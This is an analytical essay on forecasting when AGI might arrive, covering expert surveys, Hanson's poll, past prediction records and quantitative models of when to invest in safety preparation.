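AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. It invites researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences and asks when they expect certain things to become possible. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions have stayed almost identical since 2016, so the median answers can be compared across years.

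Some respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do each job better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which each event has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
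|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The order makes no sense, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. In all three surveys it is decades later. After the 2023 results, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether the respondents really expected people to have machines that were better at everything and leave them unused for several generations. The researchers who ran the survey were also puzzled.

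The order of the questions is probably part of the explanation. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. That makes people think about the hardest case. "Every task" is more abstract, and a machine learning researcher may picture benchmark tasks. The word "occupation" may also make people think about laws, unions and customers, although both questions are about what is possible, not what employers will do.

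In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and of full automation of occupations by 2037. The wording therefore changes the 10% date by ten years and the median by 69, so it affects how long people think the work could take much more than how soon they think it could be finished.

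Someone who quotes 2116 as the experts' date for AGI and someone who quotes 2047 can thus be citing the same survey. Measured from 2023, those dates are 93 and 24 years away, and much of the disagreement between "decades" and "a century" disappears once both people say which question they mean. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combines the answers to both questions instead of choosing one. He gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and argues against reporting only a median.

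In the models that Epoch AI reviewed, the longest estimates, several centuries away, came from distributions with heavy tails rather than from wording. Epoch AI interprets these tails as futures where AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has foreseen. It also found that people who gave their overall judgement expected AGI much sooner than the models predicted. The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, compared with 2045 for the weighted average of the personal and group judgements.

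### Who answers the surveys

The December 2024 survey came out only in September 2026, so its results don't reflect the progress of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses (about one in ten), and then removed people it had invited by mistake.

The sample could be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about what their field can do. But AI Impacts thinks its survey reached too few researchers at the leading companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences it uses to find participants.

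The missing researchers probably hold different views. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI would soon improve itself at an explosive rate. Company researchers see models before release, but they have also chosen to work on LLMs, work with people who made the same choice, and often own shares in their employers. Academics are more likely to know about other approaches but less likely to know how well the newest models work.

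### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI under a demanding definition. A commercial system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and running it can't cost more than five times as much as human labour.

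According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People usually quote 2050 without the condition. If the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 is included, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, and the even-chance date moves to about 2057. (This treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's forecast, so it is approximate.)

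The Institute asked when most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, which could happen years after somebody builds it. A fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey think AGI is already here under a looser definition, so agreement could take a long time.

It's strange that this date is later than the one in the AI Impacts survey. The Institute's target is easier in two respects than "every task better and more cheaply", because it leaves out physical work and allows the machine to cost more than a person. The panel also answered 16 months later, after a lot of progress. The need for agreement and the definition's reference to every occupation, which had a large effect in the AI Impacts surveys, may each explain some of the difference.

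The panel also thinks AI could have enormous effects without AGI in this sense. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, but their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by then. A forecast for AGI may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will change the world.

### Hanson's poll

The economist Robin Hanson thought it was a mistake to ask researchers about the future, because people know their own field's past much better. Starting in 2012, he instead asked about a dozen AI researchers he met how much of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the previous twenty years, and whether progress had sped up.

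Experts in Hanson's poll typically said their subfield had covered 5% to 10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, and hardly any had noticed progress accelerating. At the same pace, a subfield that had covered 10% would need another 180 years, and one that had covered 5% would need another 380. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably two to four centuries away, and his poll became the basis for one of the best-known arguments for a very long wait.

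One advantage of this method is that the answers already include any breakthroughs from those twenty years, so nobody has to guess how many more are needed. Researchers also have less reason to exaggerate past progress to a stranger than to promise future progress to a funder.

But the poll's forecasts have done badly since. Between 2012 and 2026, a typical subfield should have covered another 3.5% to 7% of the distance at the reported rates. In language, machines went from clumsy translation to writing working programs and answering research questions. Image recognition also covered far more than 7% of the distance. Robots' ability to handle unfamiliar objects has improved more slowly, so the poll may have been more accurate there.

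One reason for the failure is that the researchers judged each subfield separately, and then a single method transformed many of them at once. People who had spent twenty years on grammar or on detecting edges in photographs knew how hard those problems were with the methods they used, but they could not have known that a general learning procedure would soon make much of that work unnecessary. It is also hard to estimate what share of the necessary progress has been made when nobody knows how much is needed.

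The assumption that progress follows a straight line is another weak point. If progress depends on research effort, and effort grows at 10% a year as in the earlier illustration, the same answers of 10% and 5% imply another 22 and 29 years from 2012, or until 2034 and 2041. But then the researchers should have seen almost three times as much progress in the second decade as in the first, and most said they hadn't. In the 2012 answers, growing effort and harder problems seem to have roughly cancelled out. Four years later, after deep learning had arrived, AI Impacts asked a much larger group a similar question, and 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their career.

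The poll shows how misleading a steady rate can be just before a new method takes over, but not that the next such method is close. A forecaster who assumed in 2012 that a breakthrough was coming would have been right, but one who assumed this in 1975 would have waited a long time.

### Predictions that have already come due

For a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions, made from 1950 onwards, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of journalists and other amateurs, and like predictions that had already failed.

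The AI Impacts median of December 2024 was 18 years away, and the ranges that Sutskever and Byrnes give also cover that period. This could be the old habit of predicting twenty years, which is soon enough to interest people and far enough off that the forecaster will probably have retired by then. But accurate forecasters would also say "twenty years" if it really were twenty years away. The paper is good evidence that an expert's confidence in a date means little, but only weak evidence that the date is too early.

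More recent forecasts have often given dates that were too late. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the median forecast for when AI could do every task was 2061. The date had hardly changed by the 2022 survey, then moved 13 years earlier in 2023 and another five in 2024. Over those eight years, the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If respondents had used all the available evidence each time, later surveys should have been about as likely to move the date later as earlier. All three changes made it earlier, but three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four, so the surveys alone don't prove that researchers are too slow to change their minds.

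Experts' forecasts for some mathematical tasks seem to have been too late. VentureBeat reports that respondents to the 2023 survey expected it to take 22 years for AI to prove theorems worth publishing in a top mathematics journal. Models had successes on the First Proof problems only three years after the survey. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median forecast for when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030 among domain experts and 2035 among superforecasters. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in 2025.

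The Institute has since concluded that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. Its spring 2026 survey included a clear example. METR measures how long a software task can be, in terms of the time a skilled person needs, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected over eight months had appeared in 18 days. (Anthropic had already announced the model when the survey opened, so the ability itself didn't appear that suddenly.)

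Individual forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. In 2022 LeCun said that no model trained on text would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but GPT-4 could answer questions about this the following year. The mistake matters because he still bases his forecast on how little a system can learn from text. Musk, by contrast, predicted AI smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, but more than a year later Anthropic put the share at just over 80% for its own code.

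Amodei was wrong about the date but roughly right about the direction, as people who expect rapid progress often have been. After publishing the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their dates later. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their November 2026 update, whose title puts the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability as AI improves AI) in 2027 "after all."

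### Forecasting benchmarks and forecasting ideas

Experts have underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, but that isn't a good reason to move their forecasts of a breakthrough earlier too. Benchmark scores rise mainly through work on known methods, so an expert whose forecasts were too low may have underestimated how much money companies would spend, or how well reinforcement learning would work on problems with checkable answers. Neither mistake is evidence that the expert is also too pessimistic about finding a different way to learn.

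The mistakes are more useful evidence about whether AGI needs a breakthrough. If it doesn't, AGI could come earlier than the surveys suggest, even with no new learning algorithm for a century.

Forecasters also get more practice with benchmarks than with breakthroughs. They can make dozens of benchmark predictions a year, see how they turn out and correct a bias. Benchmarks have a scale and a recent trend, so a forecast can be slightly wrong. A breakthrough has no such scale before it happens, and people still argue afterwards about whether it was one. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolved within a year or so, and no one has had the chance to become good at predicting fundamental ideas about learning.

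Even with perfect records, it would take a very long time to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one expert gives a breakthrough a 10% chance each year and another gives it 3%. Their median waits are about seven years and 23 years. The first expert's forecast implies a 35% chance of ten years without a breakthrough, and the second's implies a 74% chance, so ten such years would favour the second forecast by only about two to one.

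## How much preparation the uncertainty warrants

Even ten more years would hardly show which forecaster was right, so people have to decide what to prepare without knowing the date. The median forecast matters less than how long a preparation takes compared with the possible waits for a breakthrough, and with how much warning people will get. Many people still go by the median, and conclude that a breakthrough fifty years away needs no attention yet.

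### Starting now or in ten years

Suppose a preparation takes ten years and has to be ready when somebody discovers the new method. One planner follows the Lindy rule with $a=16$, the number of years since deep learning. Another thinks the discovery has the same small chance every year, with a median wait of 100 years. The table shows each planner's probability that the preparation will be finished in time. The numbers are only an illustration.

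| Forecast | Start now | Start in ten years | Gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule, median 16 years | 62% | 44% | 17 points |
| Constant yearly chance, median 100 years | 93% | 87% | 6 points |

The gains come from unrounded figures. Each gain is the probability that the discovery comes between ten and twenty years from now. Both starts are too late if it comes sooner and early enough if it comes later. The second planner's median is six times as long as the first's, but their gain is only about a third as large. A third planner who was certain that the discovery would come in exactly 16 years would have the same median as the first but a gain of 100 points.

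If the new method takes five years to become powerful, and the preparation only has to be ready by then, the first planner's chances rise slightly, to 76% and 52%.

### When the gain is worth the cost

Whether 6 or 17 points is worth paying for depends on how much being ready would help. Suppose the preparation costs $100 million and waiting would save all of it. The first planner should start now if being ready in time is worth more than about $585 million, and the second if it's worth more than about $1.6 billion. One serious accident with a very powerful AI could easily cost more than either sum, so even someone who expects to wait a century can have good reason to start now.

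That assumes early work is as good as late work, but late work may be better because people who start in ten years will know more about the method they are preparing for. Suppose work that starts now has a 50% chance of fitting the new method, and work that starts in ten years has a 60% chance. Starting now still gives the first planner the better chance of having something that is both ready and suitable (31% against 27%), but waiting is better for the second (52% against 47%). So a long median favours waiting only when people would learn something useful in the meantime.

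The planners can also split the work. Many long preparations begin with a slow, cheap stage, such as training the first few specialists or agreeing on definitions. If this groundwork takes five of the ten years and is done now, the planners can wait a decade to start the expensive half and finish in year 15. The first planner's chance of being ready then rises from 44% to 52%. Doing only the groundwork now brings more than two fifths of the gain from starting everything now, perhaps for a tenth of the money. It also cuts the lead time to five years.

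### Lead time against warning time

Some people would rather wait for a clear sign that a new method leads to AGI, which works for a ten-year preparation only if the sign comes at least ten years before AGI. Byrnes expects zero to two years of warning. His critics expect more, but little in their arguments suggests ten years of widely accepted warning. A ten-year preparation therefore has to begin before the sign whichever side is right, though their disagreement matters a great deal for a preparation that takes three years.

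Ten-year lead times aren't unusual. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls in *Broad Timelines* (2026) that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what he meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Governments that want their advice today can get it only because somebody started building the field before there was demand for it.

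Byrnes thinks that even 25 years, the late end of his own range, would call for urgent planning. He wants researchers to work out how to control the new kind of AI, and how to test it in isolation, while the method is still good only for toy demonstrations. He objects to the common hope of leaving part of this work to AI itself, because by the time the new AI could contribute to safety research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it. He also expects that a cautious developer with a big lead could gain months at best by keeping its algorithm secret and testing it step by step.

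Byrnes's argument is convincing if the new method develops as fast as he predicts. But if companies spend several years running a weak and expensive version, as Greenblatt expects, they can study it and probably get useful help from it. No one can know which of them is right until the method is being developed, so anyone who gives Byrnes's view even a 20% chance should want some of the work done beforehand.

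### Is there a fire alarm for AGI?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares AGI to an alien landing. If astronomers saw a spaceship that would reach Earth in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Eliezer Yudkowsky cites the comparison in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), and adds that anyone who proposed doing nothing for now should be able to say what to do later and when, since without such a schedule they would simply be putting it off.

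The comparison leaves out the main difficulty, since the aliens are certain to come and everybody knows when. A closer analogy is a ship that may land next year or in two centuries, if it exists at all. People would still want to know which preparations take thirty years. The analogy gives a good reason to draw up the schedule but doesn't show how much to spend.

Yudkowsky's main claim is that no event will make it clear to everyone that it's time to act. He relies on a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire as smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when they were coughing. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they don't want to look foolish.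 Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, but when an alarm sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing.

He thinks AGI will have no such alarm, partly because important inventions often look decades away until shortly before they happen. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew in 1903. A commenter in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay replied that AI has had the opposite problem, because people had been predicting it within ten years for longer than the commenter had been alive. Both observations are correct, and together they suggest that experts' sense of when AGI will arrive is a poor alarm, since they expected it too soon for decades and may expect it too late next time.

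Forecasts may give no warning either, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay explained with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up expects to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Similarly, the planner who assumes a constant yearly chance will still give a median of 100 years just before the discovery. The Lindy rule does even worse because its forecast lengthens as time passes. If the breakthrough comes in 20 years, the rule will by then give a median wait of 36 years, up from 16 today. People who plan to act once the forecasts get short may therefore never see that happen.

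Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that Yudkowsky gives too much weight to a single signal. People often ignore real alarms, and groups also start to act for other reasons, such as when evidence builds up or one person speaks first. If she is right, people who worry about AGI needn't wait for an event that convinces everybody, and can do a lot just by saying openly what they think.

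The record since then supports parts of both positions. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, many people once thought that AI would have to be close to AGI before it could play Go, pass a Turing test or create art. AI did all three and, as Yudkowsky predicted, there was no general agreement that AGI was imminent. But concern about AI has grown enormously even without a single event that everybody accepted as the alarm.

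People could also choan advance in AI to serve as an alarm. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out that we react to fire alarms because we have practised since childhood, and suggested that a somewhat arbitrary advance might work if people had trained to respond to it. A government could decide now how it will respond when a new method first learns a skilled job from a few weeks of practice on fewer than a hundred chips, and rehearse that response. The alarm would still be useless for any preparation that takes longer than the warning it gives. Another reader suggested asking anyone who proposes an alarm how much notice it would give.

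### The case for waiting

The best argument for waiting is that people understand a danger better when it's close. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls this nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI and then find that another problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the safety problem anyway. He thought research on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much if done decades early.

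The history of AI supports him. In 2014 nobody could have developed safety techniques for LLMs based on transformers, because the transformer wasn't invented until 2017. Anyone who designed detailed controls for the leading systems of the time, such as programs that learned Atari games, would have had to redo much of the work. If AGI needs another new method, people who design detailed controls for LLMs today may have to do the same.

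Ord also explains which work should come early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, somebody should find out soon. Training pays off for longer the earlier it happens. Money and recruits multiply, and he thought that an hour spent on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through stages in a fixed order, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. (He was least sure about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of only a year or two.)

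Resources grow only if somebody works on growing them, so this argument doesn't justify doing nothing, although people sometimes use it that way. A reader of Ord's essay also doubted that a movement can grow on plans alone, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while those who only talk about it attract people who like to talk. Ord accepted that some early research is necessary, both to attract researchers and to find out whether a danger is real.

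### Three models of timing

Owen Cotton-Barratt tried to put numbers on the choice. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared safety work for a world where AGI comes soon, within 20 years, with work for a world where it comes later, in 20 to 70 years. He assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work is therefore worth less when many other people will work on the problem too. The value of work for the early case ($S$) relative to work for the later one ($L$) is

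$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)}=\frac{p(S)}{p(L)}\times\frac{n(S)}{n(L)}\times\frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each case, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is the total effort the problem will receive before people need the solution. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work for the early case about 3.3 times as valuable. His colleagues thought that case much less likely, but each contribution to it counts for more because the early problem gets so little work in total.

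His second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase in the total effort on a problem today keeps the total 1% higher permanently. The length of the wait then doesn't matter, only the probabilities and the amount of past work. His colleagues estimated that the later problem had received three times as much work, which makes work for the earlier case 0.66 times as valuable as work for the later one. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the two models.

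The probabilities have changed since 2015, so the table replaces them with the two forecasts from the lead time example and keeps his other estimates. It treats the breakthrough as if it were the arrival of AGI. Figures above 1 favour the early case.

| Forecast | $p(S)/p(L)$ | Direct value only | Growth effects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, 2015 | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Constant yearly chance, median 100 years | 0.51 | 7.6 | 1.5 |
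| Lindy rule, median 16 years | 2.2 | 32 | 6.5 |

On these numbers, even someone who expects to wait a century should prioritize the next twenty years. But the other estimates are also from 2015, and people have done much more work on early AGI since then. If the two problems had received equal work so far, the 1.5 in the middle row would fall to 0.51, and growth effects would again favor the later case. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues also disagreed widely. Combining their lowest estimates gives a direct-value ratio of 0.12, and combining their highest gives 153, so the model is more useful for understanding what the answer depends on than for finding the answer.

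Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, asked how quickly donors should spend their money. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing risk from AGI. Each year the funder can invest it, pay for research, or buy influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Research and influence make the world better prepared, and the chance that AGI goes well rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A program searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance that AGI goes well. These are the shares of its capital the funder should spend each year up to 2030.

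| How hard it is to make AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

At the time, the community's donors were spending at most 3% a year, less than the recommended rate in every scenario. The differences between the rows come from the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard and AGI is decades away, early spending achieves little, so the funder saves until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

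Choosing the best spending schedule matters much less when the expected date is later. With a median of 2030, the best schedule did 12% to 39% better than spending 4% a year, compared with 2% to 12% better with a median of 2050. Donors who expect a long wait therefore lose little by choosing a roughly sensible rate.

In the model, if an alarm gave the funder six months' notice of AGI and the funder could spend a tenth of its money in that time, the outcome improved by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money, it improved by 56%. Surprisingly, the prospect of an alarm also made it better to spend more beforehand. The value of an alarm gives people who want to prepare a strong reason to decide in advance what they would do with a year's notice.

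The model's inputs are much weaker than its mathematics. It has around 40 adjustable numbers, and Cook writes that he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more." The model leaves out research by anyone else, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AGI is a long way off. It also treats invested money as safe. Of the $32.3 billion they counted as available to their community for all causes, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Plans to save money for a late AGI should allow for such losses.

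Ord's 2026 essay uses a much simpler method. His median date for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he puts the chance of such AI within five years at only one in five. Another book, which he once thought it was too late to write, therefore keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The Lindy rule with $a=16$ gives almost the same answer, 76%. Ord guesses that when somebody's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best option about half the time.

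He thinks the world does too little to prepare for early AGI, while the specialists may do too little for a late one. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also concludes that different groups should focus on different timelines. People who can already do useful safety work should probably concentrate on the next few years, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Donors can do more good if AGI comes around 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well.

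A new learning method could also make earlier preparations useless. Cook and Corlouer allow for this by assuming that all research loses value at the same rate, about 3% a year. But the risk varies a lot from one preparation to another, so planners have to judge each one separately.

### Which preparations survive a change of method

Ideally, a preparation should work whether the breakthrough comes early or late, and even if the new methods are unlike today's. The table compares five common preparations. The lead times and ratings are rough judgements.

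| Preparation | Lead time | AGI soon, from LLMs | AGI later, from a new method that needs huge compute | AGI later, from a new method that needs little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers and officials | 5 to 10 years | Partly in time | Useful | Useful |
| Public bodies with technical staff | 3 to 10 years | Partly in time | Useful | Useful |
| General theory of how learning systems acquire goals | 10 years or more | Probably too late | Useful if general enough | Useful if general enough |
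| Rules for large data centres | 2 to 5 years | Useful | Useful | Nearly useless |
| Safety techniques for LLMs | 1 to 3 years | Very useful | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The first three take longest and depend least on the method, so they gain most from an early start. A person who has learned to investigate an unfamiliar AI system can investigate a different one in 2045. Forethought notes that contacting school and university students makes little sense if AI research will be fully automated by 2027, but makes much more sense if that happens in 2035 or 2045. The same goes for supporting junior politicians, who need years to reach powerful offices, and for building up AI safety research in China.

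How useful rules for data centres would be depends on how much compute a breakthrough system would need, which is disputed. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The inefficient early system that Greenblatt imagines would need about 30 times as much, so the rule would cover it. Byrnes's method would need about a 500th of the limit, which costs around $13,000 at 2025 prices. A limit low enough to include it would also apply to a huge number of harmless projects. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such a system once they know how. He thinks it would be only marginally helpful for governments to know what the giant data centres are doing.

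But these rules are worth having, because LLMs may become AGI after all and a new method may well need a lot of compute at first. Legislators could keep the rules useful for longer by giving a public body the power to change what triggers them. A test of what a system can do, or how quickly it learns, would still work if the compute limit no longer identified the systems that matter.

Techniques for LLMs are the hardest to carry over. A popular one is to read the chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works on a problem, for signs of bad intentions. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord supports an immediate ban on chains of thought that people can't monitor. That would help with LLMs, but a system that didn't reason in words would have no chain of thought to read. Forethought suggests that LLMs may also be unusually safe because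 they learn a great deal about human values from human text. A system that learned from scratch to win strategy games would lack that advantage.

Cook guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on LLMs would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. He thought influence over companies would fade faster, losing half its value in under three years, partly because other companies may overtake the ones being influenced. Those are good reasons not to stockpile such work for a distant date, but not to stop it, since it has a short lead time and protects people against the LLMs they already use.

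Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that governments shouldn't base policy on any one forecast. They recommend resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, whatever happens. Their examples include technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, reporting of AI accidents, and better defences against cyberattacks. Most of these would help whether future AI uses LLMs or a completely new method, and many would be useful even if AGI never came.

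Resilience still requires some forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour competition and openly released models, to limit the harm any single company's failure can do, but they acknowledge that such measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. Anyone who takes Byrnes's scenario seriously will accept their first list and reject much of the second. In his interview, Ord calls it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. A government that only did things nobody could later criticise would never prepare for an early breakthrough.

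William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that some work can wait, because advanced AI could help solve many of the problems it creates. But other problems arise before that help exists, or are very hard to reverse. For example, if a small group uses AI to seize power, it will also decide what later AI works on. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want people to decide early who may claim resources in space and how to treat AI systems that may have feelings, because the first decisions could last a very long time.

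This test is useful here because it doesn't require a date. A planner can ask whether people could still fix a problem after a powerful new method appeared. If they could, work on it can wait even if the breakthrough is close. If they couldn't, and the solution takes ten years, somebody should start now even if the breakthrough is probably fifty years away.

### What it costs to be early

Preparing too soon can waste money, but losing credibility may be worse. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that if AGI has a 1% chance of coming soon, in most of the other 99% of cases people will look back and think the chance was zero. Anyone who spent twenty years preparing will look foolish, and may find it harder to get attention when the danger is real. Ord shares this worry, and advises people not to say things now that would discredit them if AGI took decades. They can reduce this risk by giving a range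 of dates instead of a single year.

An early rule can also do harm if it targets the wrong method. Byrnes complains that campaigns against AI focus so heavily on LLMs that researchers who want to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He thinks most of these researchers are sincere. A law that made only LLMs more expensive to develop could push talent towards the search for a replacement, which he hopes will fail. Research on how the brain learns could also do harm, because a safety researcher who understood it well enough to predict the dangers of an AI that learned the same way might also have worked out how to build one.

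Preparation also takes people away from other work. A good researcher who prepares for a method that nobody has invented isn't working on the faults of systems that millions of people use. Early preparation is therefore easiest to justify when it takes few resources or also helps with present problems, as training and technical staff in government do.

### Do tiny probabilities justify anything?

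A common objection is that this reasoning has no limit. If AGI might end humanity, then almost any expense seems worthwhile, however small the chance that it helps. The same argument would justify spending a fortune on every imaginable disaster.

Very high stakes are a weaker reason to act than they look. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that high estimates of the risk to humanity tend to weaken the case for reducing it. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century and survives this one, it can expect about five centuries in all, including this one. At a risk of 1%, it can expect about a hundred. Preventing extinction today therefore saves a much shorter future when the risk is higher. The case is strong again if the danger is concentrated in a short period and then falls, but people who rely on that assumption have to argue for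 it.

Planners can avoid the problem by leaving the distant future out of the calculation. For the planner who expects a century's wait, starting the $100 million preparation now gains 6 points. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new method would cause a disaster if people were unprepared, and a 5% chance that this preparation would prevent it. The early start then has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a disaster. If the disaster would kill one in a thousand people alive today, or about eight million, the early start saves 5,000 lives on average, at $20,000 each. Rich countries routinely spend far more than that to prevent a road death.

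All of those inputs are invented. If the preparation had only a 0.05% chance of working, it would cost $2 million per life saved, which some governments will still pay. If the chance were one in a million, the cost would be about $1 billion per life, and the planner should spend the money on something else.
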